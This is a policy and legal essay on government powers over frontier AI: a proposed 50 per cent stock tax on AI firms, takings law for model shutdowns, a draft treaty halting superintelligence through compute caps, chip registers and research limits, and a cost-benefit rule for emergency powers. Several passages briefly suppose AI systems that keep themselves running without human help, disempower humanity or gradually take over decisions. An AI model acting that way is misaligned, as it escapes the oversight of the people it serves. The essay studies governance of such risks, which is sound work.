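The idea comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed that AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* state that AI derives its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", meaning the books, songs, code and conversations on which companies trained their models, mostly without asking or paying. On this reasoning, the public should share in the wealth.

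Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, replied in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that nearly everything people make relies on earlier knowledge, so the same reasoning would justify taking a house or a refrigerator. He also noted that the plan would not specifically compensate the writers whose work the companies used. Both objections are sound. The argument from collective knowledge supports taxing AI companies, but it doesn't explain why the right share is half, and it applies rather poorly to chipmakers, which the bill also covers.

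*Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) quotes a better argument from Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They say that if AI replaces workers, the government will collect less tax on wages just as more people need its help, so it should own part of the AI that replaces those workers.

The main terms are these:

- The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, large models or advanced robotics.
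- The company must issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury holds half of every class, whatever the company's charter says.
- It must do the same whenever it issues shares later, including shares for employees.
- A company with other businesses must separate them from its AI business within 90 days.
- A commission of seven, which the president appoints from lists that congressional leaders supply, votes the shares and puts its own representatives on the boards.
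- Congress may spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year on payments to the public and on services such as health care.

BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists Sanders's bill as in committee since the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but Trump could veto a new version.

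### What an investor would lose

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion before the bill appeared, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Suppose a similar company is worth $1,000 billion and has 100 shares, ten of which belong to one investor. To give the public half, the company issues 100 new shares to the Treasury. The investor still has ten shares, but her stake falls from 10% to 5%. If the government instead bought half of everyone's shares at the market price, she would receive cash for the five she gave up.

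| | Her stake | Value of her shares | Cash she receives | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | $100 billion | – | – |
| Stock tax | 5% | $50 billion | None | None |
| Compensated purchase | 5% | $50 billion | $50 billion | $500 billion |

These figures assume that the change does not affect the company's value. If investors expected the new directors to run it less profitably and its value fell to $800 billion, her 5 per cent would be worth $40 billion.

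The rule on later share issues makes the tax a continuing levy on raising money, although Sanders calls it "one-time". If the company above sells new shares for $10 billion, it must give the fund an equal number. The company is then worth $1,010 billion. The fund holds $505 billion, the new investors hold $10 billion, and the earlier private owners are left with $495 billion, so raising $10 billion has cost them $5 billion. A company could avoid this by borrowing, but that would increase its risk of bankruptcy.

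*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is about right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but it's unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares. To cover the payments from dividends, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, because private owners would receive as much as the fund. Some AI companies have no profits to distribute. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025.

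Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the public could sell some shares regularly or borrow against them. Avi-Yonah objects that regular sales would eventually use up the stake. Borrowing would leave taxpayers with the debt if share prices fell, which undercuts Sanders's assurance that the companies would bear any losses.

### Voluntary stakes and a state-run project

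Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the Trump administration in 2025 that AI companies donate shares to a public fund, according to Quartz. Trump has said that a public stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* relays a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to go into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that nobody had published any details as of July.

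The administration already owns about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, bought with money Congress had set aside for grants. CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts about 30 such deals across several departments.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard voluntary stakes in AI companies as a form of corruption, in which the president quietly gives up regulation in exchange for shares. They have their own proposal to defend, but the risk is real. There is also a risk of coercion, because after Lutnick's export letter and the threats that followed, a company might donate shares mainly to stay out of trouble. A tax that Congress enacts for every large company is at least harder to use as a reward or a punishment.

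A government could also develop AI itself. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The programme would rely on private companies. Congress would give them long-term contracts, and the Pentagon would give their orders the highest priority under the rules it uses for weapons. A much more far-reaching 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would have member states jointly run a single laboratory and bar anyone else from building the most advanced systems.

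A government that builds its own laboratory takes nobody's property, but it needs a lot of money. The Congressional Research Service puts AI investment in the United States at close to $600 billion for 2026. Britain's sovereign AI fund, launched that year to invest in start-ups, has £500 million, about a thousandth of that. Unlike in 1946, the government would have to outbid private companies for equipment and researchers, or take what those companies have.

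The best argument for a state project is that the people deciding how much risk to accept would not be competing for customers. But researchers at Forethought, a non-profit, argued in 2024 that merging the West's leading AI projects into one would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. That objection seems decisive unless the project has overseers who do not answer to the official running it.

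### When the government must pay

A court deciding whether the Constitution requires compensation would work through the question roughly as follows.

1. Has the government taken the property or moved in? If so, it must pay, however small the part. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) the Supreme Court required compensation for a cable company's equipment on the roof of a New York apartment building. Temporary seizures count too. After the government took over coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, the Court made it cover one mine's losses.
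2. Has a rule left the property with no economic value? In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) a developer had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state banned building there. The Court held that the state must pay unless existing property law already forbade the use.
3. Does a rule merely reduce the value? The court then weighs the owner's loss and expectations against the character of the government's action, as courts did with the pandemic closures. The test comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The railway company lost, because it could still run the station profitably.
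4. Did the government destroy the property to avert a danger? It may then owe nothing.

Two cases support this last exception. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered the felling of red cedars that carried a fungus deadly to apple trees. The cedars were healthy and their owners had done nothing wrong, but the Court held that the state could sacrifice one kind of property to save another that was worth more to the public. The owners could keep the timber but received nothing for the lost value of the standing trees. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the case about the oil terminals in Manila, the army had paid for the fuel it used or destroyed but owed nothing for the terminals themselves.

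### A model switched off for a month, or for good

Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year from one model, and officials order the model offline for a month. The company would lose about $4 billion in sales and almost certainly get no compensation. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that even a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a court would apply the *Penn Central* test, and a month's sales are a small part of what the company is worth.

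In an even closer case, the government ordered gold mines to close in 1942 so that the miners would move to work more useful to the war. In 1958 the Court refused the owners compensation because officials had never taken possession of the mines. But if officials ran the model themselves during the month, the company could demand payment, as the landlords did over the eviction moratorium.

A permanent ban is harder to predict. The company would rely on *Lucas*, arguing that a model nobody may use is as worthless as a beach lot nobody may build on. The government has three answers:

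- *Lucas* concerned land. The same opinion warned that owners of other property should expect new rules that might make it worthless. In 1979 the Court had upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers without compensation, partly because the owners could still keep them.
- The relevant property may be the whole business. A company that loses one model out of six has not lost everything.
- The model was dangerous, so *Miller* applies.

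The company would probably lose if officials could show a real danger. Its claim would be much stronger if officials had banned its model but left a rival's equally capable one on sale. *Miller* does not clearly settle what happens if the danger later proves imaginary, because nobody doubted that the fungus killed apple trees. Congress could settle that question with a statute that compensates the company only if an independent inquiry finds that the model was safe. A Lockean and someone who regards property as a public institution could both accept that rule.

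The government could owe compensation even for taking a copy of a company's model. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. A company would have a strong claim if officials obtained its model's weights for testing and then passed them to a state laboratory.

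### Why a tax in stock raises a different question

The government doesn't compensate people for the taxes they pay, so if Sanders's measure is a tax, most of the steps above don't apply. Somin says the measure is an obvious taking whatever Sanders calls it, because the government would seize control of the companies along with the money. He argues that if this counted as a tax, Congress could also take half of anyone's house and call it a tax in kind.

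Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a tax need not be in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax from oyster packers in empty shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds. But the packers owed only a tenth of their shells. A better precedent for Somin is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court found that a raisin price-support programme had committed a taking by requiring growers to hand over 47 per cent of one year's crop. But Congress had not enacted that programme as a tax, and the raisins already existed when the government took them, whereas Sanders would have companies create new shares. Investors would keep all their existing shares, though each share would lose some of its value and voting power.

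Even a genuine tax may be unconstitutional if it is "direct" and Congress doesn't divide it among the states by population. A tax on owning property is direct. Dividing this one by population would be unworkable, because a state with many people and no AI companies would still owe its full portion. Sanders's bill therefore calls the measure an "excise tax" on AI activity, which need only be uniform across the country. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1911 for a tax on doing business as a corporation. But Congress based that tax on a year's income, whereas this one takes half the ownership regardless of how much the company did that year, so a court could easily decide that it is a tax on property. The Congressional Research Service says only that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality.

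### Control, investment and trust

Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and the bill would probably achieve that. The fund would have half the votes, so it could block any resolution. It would also usually win board elections, since some private shareholders never vote. Its directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it.

This control would come with few of the safeguards that apply to regulators. If the fund's directors persuaded a board to shelve a model, no official would have issued an order, so the company could not demand the findings, hearing or time limit that the FRONTIER Act would require. The commission would have to publish every quarter how it votes its shares, which is more than most private owners do, but a record of votes for directors would not show why a board withheld a model.

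Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the commission is modelled on the Federal Reserve to shield the fund from political pressure. The bill lets the president dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but that protection may not survive *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill. The commission's lawyers could argue that voting shares is an investor's business and not executive power. If that argument failed, the president could replace the people who vote half the shares of every large AI company. Somin had already advised Sanders's supporters not to create powers they would hate to see Trump use, and the decision strengthens his case.

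The government would also be regulating companies it owned, which Senator Angus King of Maine called a "built-in conflict of interest" in *Government stakes in AI* (Chalfant, 2026). If a shutdown order cut the value of the $1,000 billion company by 5 per cent, the fund would lose $25 billion, leaving less for the yearly payments. Even the small voluntary stakes that Trump has discussed would create this conflict. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help it grow. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia worried that officials would favour companies in which the government had a stake when awarding contracts. Sanders's bill reduces that danger among the largest companies, because the public would own half of each, but officials would still have a reason to favour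 them over smaller competitors.

The effect on investment depends on whether investors believe the tax will stop at half. A tax on existing wealth can't discourage work already done, and half of a very profitable company may still be worth financing. But a company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would lose half its stock, which gives founders good reason to stay small. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the definitions also cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. Ninety days is far too short to divide companies of that size, and Bentham's warning about sudden changes to property rules applies to the deadline even if one accepts the tax.

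Customers abroad would have doubts too. The June export order showed them that Washington could cut off their access overnight, and a government with directors on the board could also influence what the models do and what happens to users' data. Other governments could distrust American technology companies over their ties to the state, as American officials have long distrusted Chinese ones. Britain already describes its AI fund as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers.

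The funds that Sanders cites as models avoid most of these problems. Norway's fund invests only abroad and, as TAG24 notes, holds no more than 10 per cent of any listed company. Alaska's receives oil revenue without owning the oil companies. The closest equivalent for sharing the gains from AI would be a smaller, non-voting stake, like the one in economist Dean Baker's proposal that all corporations give the government stock instead of paying income tax. Such a stake would still tempt officials to protect share prices but would not let them run the companies.

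Avi-Yonah cares more about control than revenue and recommends a "golden share", a special share that carries a veto over certain decisions. The US government's golden share in US Steel lets the president block plant closures, among other things. A golden share in an AI company could cover only a few decisions, such as releasing a model that had failed an independent safety test. Congress could give a regulator the same veto by statute without the government owning a share, and the company could then challenge its use in court.

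## A worldwide halt to superintelligence

A golden share or a shutdown order affects only companies that one government can control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped its own developers, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The paper, by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, includes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt.

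Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. They believe that developers do not know how to control such a system and that building one could plausibly end in human extinction. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry. The halt would last until researchers had learned how to control superintelligence, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign an agreement to halt.

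### From a compute cap to a treaty

The idea is a few years old. Miotti (2025) wrote *Taking control* for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, though the paper carries a later date. It proposed a worldwide cap on training at 10²⁴ operations. Only the joint international laboratory that he and two colleagues had also proposed in 2023 could exceed the cap. Officials would also hold shutdown drills every few months, for example by withdrawing ChatGPT for a few minutes.

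Above a second threshold, set below the cap, a company would have to prove its system safe before building it. Miotti concedes that experts do not know how to prove this, so at first the rule would work as a ban. He proposed that one country first impose a cap alone, perhaps by an order of the US executive branch. A president who did that without a statute would face the objection that defeated Truman in the steel case. Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but none has.

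Scher and colleagues keep the figure of 10²⁴ but don't make a joint laboratory part of the halt. They describe in much more detail how governments would track chips, and they add limits on research.

### Who could still train a model

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance approval, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
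| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

The upper limit on training compute is a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's, and those laws only impose duties on larger models. Companies could continue running their existing models, so customers would keep today's service but lose whatever later models might have done for them, in medicine for instance. The treaty's technical body could exempt activities it thought safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

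The middle band would affect many organisations that have no interest in superintelligence. For example, a bank in Toronto that wanted to train a fraud-detection model with 10²³ operations would have to show the technical body all its code and training data, including its customers' records, though the body's staff could not take copies. The bank would then need written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. Either could refuse, and the article on training sets no deadline or criteria for their decisions. American courts objected to much the same faults in the licensing of encryption software.

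The draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That rule is sensible between governments, because they cannot inspect each other's intentions. Congress could not use this presumption in a criminal law that made intent part of the offence. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove such an intent and that judges may not tell juries to presume it. Congress could avoid the problem by making it a crime to exceed the limits, whatever the purpose.

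### A register of chips

Limits on training are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The draft would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would submit a register of these chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified that they had been destroyed.

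The number 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running efficiently need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model, but training a prohibited one would be impractical.

The owner of a large data centre would keep it but could use it only for permitted work, such as running old models, with inspectors in the building. A start-up with 40 chips might have to move them into somebody else's data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way, but those customers chose the arrangement and can leave it. Cloud customers would also lose some privacy, because inspectors would need to see enough of what each chip was doing to tell training from ordinary use. Chips that could securely report this themselves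 would reduce the intrusion, but the draft's commentary puts them two to five years away.

On compensation, Scher and colleagues say only that the American government might use its power to take property for public use if it pays the owner. Courts would probably require less compensation than this suggests. An owner whose chips officials had seized would have a good claim, but one who could no longer train new models would probably lose, because the chips could still earn money in other ways. The Supreme Court has also said that ordinary safety inspections are not usually takings. Congress might still want to pay more than the courts would require, because officials would need engineers and companies to help find the chips.

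### Research that nobody may do

The most intrusive provision is a response to better training methods, which each year have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 unregistered chips could train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

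The draft would therefore prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. It defines the methods behind frontier models broadly, including training algorithms, data selection and ways of spreading work across many chips. A doctoral student who found a way to train language models with half the computing power would have to stop that work, and presumably could not publish what she had found.

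Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would watch them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes. Most would have done nothing wrong, and some would come under suspicion because of a colleague's report.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but say they see no alternative. Their logic is sound, because a compute cap would gradually stop working without limits on research. But the halt would then depend on keeping ideas from spreading for decades. The government kept Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb out of print for only a few months, and using that article still required a large industry, whereas using the student's paper would require only some chips.

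### Enforcement, and who would be in charge

Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country, member or not, worked towards superintelligence, the members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. According to the draft's commentary, keeping chips in a few known places makes them easier to disable. A country could therefore lose its data centres under a treaty it never consented to.

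An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Everyone else would live under rules that only those two could change. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. That is a better sunset clause than most national emergency laws have. However, the halt itself has no end date, and either member could veto a proposal to relax it.

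The veto also causes problems for verification. The council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and it acts by consensus. On that wording, China could block an inspection in China. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these visits, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even so, no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention. Scher and colleagues rely on each power's own intelligence services to make up for the weakness in inspections.

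### What nuclear inspectors can verify

The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. They measure the uranium and plutonium at a site, compare the result with the operator's records, and leave cameras and seals in place between visits. They also take swabs, which can reveal traces of undeclared material. These inspections work well for material a country has declared.

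Nuclear inspection has been poor at detecting hidden weapons programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting regularly. In response, governments drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country may decline to join it.

North Korea shows a different weakness, in enforcement rather than detection. In 1992 the Agency's samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea then refused further access, expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Agency could only report the matter to the Security Council, whose permanent members still had the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

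Hidden chips would be a problem too. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Enforcing the limit of 16 would therefore depend largely on sales records and informers. Inspectors would also have to learn what a chip was computing, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is dangerous regardless of its stated use.

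The larger difference is how much time other countries would have to respond. North Korea's first test came fourteen years after the suspicious samples. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that kept its chips and decided to break the agreement might need much less time, leaving the others little chance to intervene.

The nuclear system offers a model for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and which China claims as its territory. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors under an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover Taiwan's chip factories without settling its political status.

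### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument for such controls in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, meaning useful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology once it has been discovered.

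He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear explosion from ordinary household materials. Among billions of people, some would have done it. Police usually arrive after a crime, and no authority can make every state cooperate, so little would have stopped them. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually reach a capability that makes devastation extremely likely unless they have left this condition behind. Leaving it would take two things:

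- preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a forbidden act;
- global governance strong enough to stop states from racing each other into disaster.

Bostrom illustrates the first with a device that everyone would wear around the neck. It would have cameras and microphones, software would look for forbidden activity, and officers would review anything suspicious.

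A system that could enforce a worldwide halt to superintelligence could also find every dissident. The economist Bryan Caplan warned in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government might make tyranny permanent. Past totalitarian states weakened partly because their people, and even their leaders, could see that freer countries were doing better. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compare with.

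Bostrom accepts the danger. He says his hypothesis gives one reason for such powers but does not show that they would be worth having overall. He also thinks good design could reduce the risk. Several independent parties might have to consent before anyone could use the system, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. This answer is reasonable in theory, but it depends on those parties staying independent of an authority that can watch them all.

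The treaty would avoid the worst of this because it would monitor chips and a fairly small profession and leave most people alone. It would leave two rival powers in place, so neither could use it to rule the other. Each could still misuse the monitoring at home, for example by treating an AI researcher who criticizes the government as a suspect. And if forbidden methods leaked and made home computers dangerous, governments would have to choose between monitoring everyone and giving up the halt. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would be morally undesirable, which is one reason they want to stop the research first.

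Supporters of a halt answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that without one, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, with more power than any government has had. This argument is strong if someone is about to build a superintelligence that its makers can control, but much weaker if the technology is far away, because the monitoring would still begin at once.

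### What a treaty cannot override

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. It then has the same rank as federal statutes, below the Constitution. In 1953 Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. A military court tried her without a civilian jury, under a federal statute and an agreement with Britain that left such cases to the American forces. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Supreme Court held by six to two that the military could not try her. Justice Black reasoned that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from constitutional limits.

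Only three other justices joined that opinion, but the Court has since treated the principle as settled. The Court relied on it in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), which concerned a law against displaying signs critical of a foreign government near its embassy. The government defended the law partly by citing its international duty to protect diplomats, but the Court struck the law down as a restriction on political speech.

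This rule would affect the parts of a worldwide halt differently. A cap on training regulates what companies do with machines, so it would probably survive unless judges came to regard training a model as a form of expression. A ban on publishing a new training method would be a prior restraint, and the treaty would not lower the standard the government had to meet. Inspectors would also need to respect the Fourth Amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each country take account of its own constitutional rules on searches, and the American law that implements it requires officials to get a warrant if an owner refuses entry. That delay is tolerable at a chemical plant, but it would matter more in an AI inspection if someone could erase the evidence in an hour.

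### The Sanders–Casar ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development there until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. It would also commit the country to seeking international agreements to the same end.

The bill's definition of superintelligence has already changed once. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Some models already on sale arguably do that. According to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of their press release, the version they introduced on 23 September covers an AI that exceeds human performance "across most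 domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

The narrower wording is an improvement, but a developer still can't tell in advance whether a model will fall under it. Engineers can count operations while a model trains, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. Due process requires that people be able to know what a criminal law forbids, and violations here could bring up to 20 years in prison. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose a compute limit because no one can do that yet.

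A company that broke the rules would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) says the company would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. Shareholders could lose most of their investment, and employees working on unrelated products would lose their jobs. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If officials misjudged a model and had it destroyed, nobody could restore it, but keeping the weights of a dangerous model would risk their theft.

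The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Like Sanders's stock tax, the bill is still in committee and will lapse in January, and the president could veto it if Democrats revive it. Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make the bill a priority if the party won Congress. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

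### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, are talking about AI, but not about a halt. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

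After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). China's official news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, a goal compatible with almost any policy.

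On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips only days before the summit, and China was threatening countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). A joint chip register would require each side to show the other exactly which chips it had. But American policy currently aims to keep China behind, and Chinese companies are trying to build their own supply.

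Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel could be one such first step. It requires neither side to give up any computing power, and the first time one government reports an accident in its own laboratories, the other will learn something about whether it can believe such reports. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

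## Arguments for and against extraordinary powers over AI

Scher and colleagues want governments to halt AI before anyone has built the system they fear. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that in a speech on 2 December 2026, Senator Sanders urged Congress to act just as early and said he would bring back his ban on superintelligence in January. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so supporters of extraordinary powers have to explain why governments should not wait for better evidence.

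### The case for acting early

Governments usually correct mistakes after the event. Regulators withdraw a drug that turns out to be harmful, and courts make the manufacturer pay the patients. This approach fails if nobody can undo the harm, and a dangerous AI model may be hard to withdraw because it is easy to copy. Barnett notes that a company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines, so a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that no copies remained.

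Harm may also come faster than legislation. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, when Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wanted to pass it before the current Congress ends.

Barnett's main argument is that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all. He lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse:

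- better training methods;
- new designs that need far less computing power;
- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of a model that can keep itself running without human help.

Restricting AI could also become politically harder as voters come to depend on it and its makers gain influence. Nobody can measure how close any of this is, so a government that waits for a clear signal may act too late.

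In its strongest form, the argument for extraordinary powers is that a government can later lift restrictions it imposed on AI too early, but restrictions it imposes too late may no longer work.

### How well the premises hold

The asymmetry holds only if governments lift restrictions, and France's terrorism powers show that they sometimes keep them. A power is especially hard to reverse if its holders can use it against the people who would repeal it.

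Barnett's own recommendations largely avoid this problem. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. None of these measures stops anyone from using or building a model. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. A chip register would therefore be much cheaper to set up now than later, which is a good argument for modest early action.

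The closing window for controlling AI through chips is a weaker argument for sweeping powers, because tracking chips does not slow improvements in training methods. Barnett cites estimates that these improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The slow rate, which Scher and colleagues assume, leaves time to write a careful law. At the fast rate, the computing needed falls a hundredfold in less than 14 months, and only limits on research would keep the window open for long. Because those limits are so intrusive, a government should want much better evidence about the rate before it imposes them.

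The slowness of legislatures is a reason to pass a law before a crisis, not a reason for officials to act without one. Congress can also move quickly when frightened. In March 1933 it passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day, though few members had seen the text. Commerce took three days to act against Anthropic's models because it already had a statute to cite, even if a doubtful one. A law written in calm conditions could let officials act as quickly, with better limits.

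There may also be no clear point at which to declare an emergency. Benjamin Boudreaux, who has modelled how people might gradually hand their decisions over to AI, warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there might be no "clear, dramatic moment" of loss. If he is right, a shutdown order would do little, because people would be giving up control through thousands of convenient choices. Ordinary laws on where people may rely on AI would suit that danger better. Allowing officials to use emergency powers before any sign of danger appears would also leave no limit on when they could use them.

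### A decision rule with invented figures

Much of this disagreement comes down to a few quantities. A simple rule is that a government should act if

p × e × H > C + q × A

On the left, p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm it would do, and e is the share of that harm the measure would prevent. On the right, C is the cost of the measure, q is the chance that officials abuse it, and A is the damage that abuse would do.

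Suppose Congress is considering a ten-year power to suspend AI models. The danger it is meant to address has a 1 per cent chance of being real and would do $1,000 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. The power costs $0.5 billion, and a 2 per cent chance that officials will abuse it and do $100 billion of damage adds an expected $2 billion, so the total expected cost is $2.5 billion. If the power would avert 30 per cent of the expected harm, it is worth $3 billion and Congress should grant it. If it would avert only 20 per cent, perhaps because copies of the weights are probably in circulation, it is worth $2 billion and Congress should refuse.

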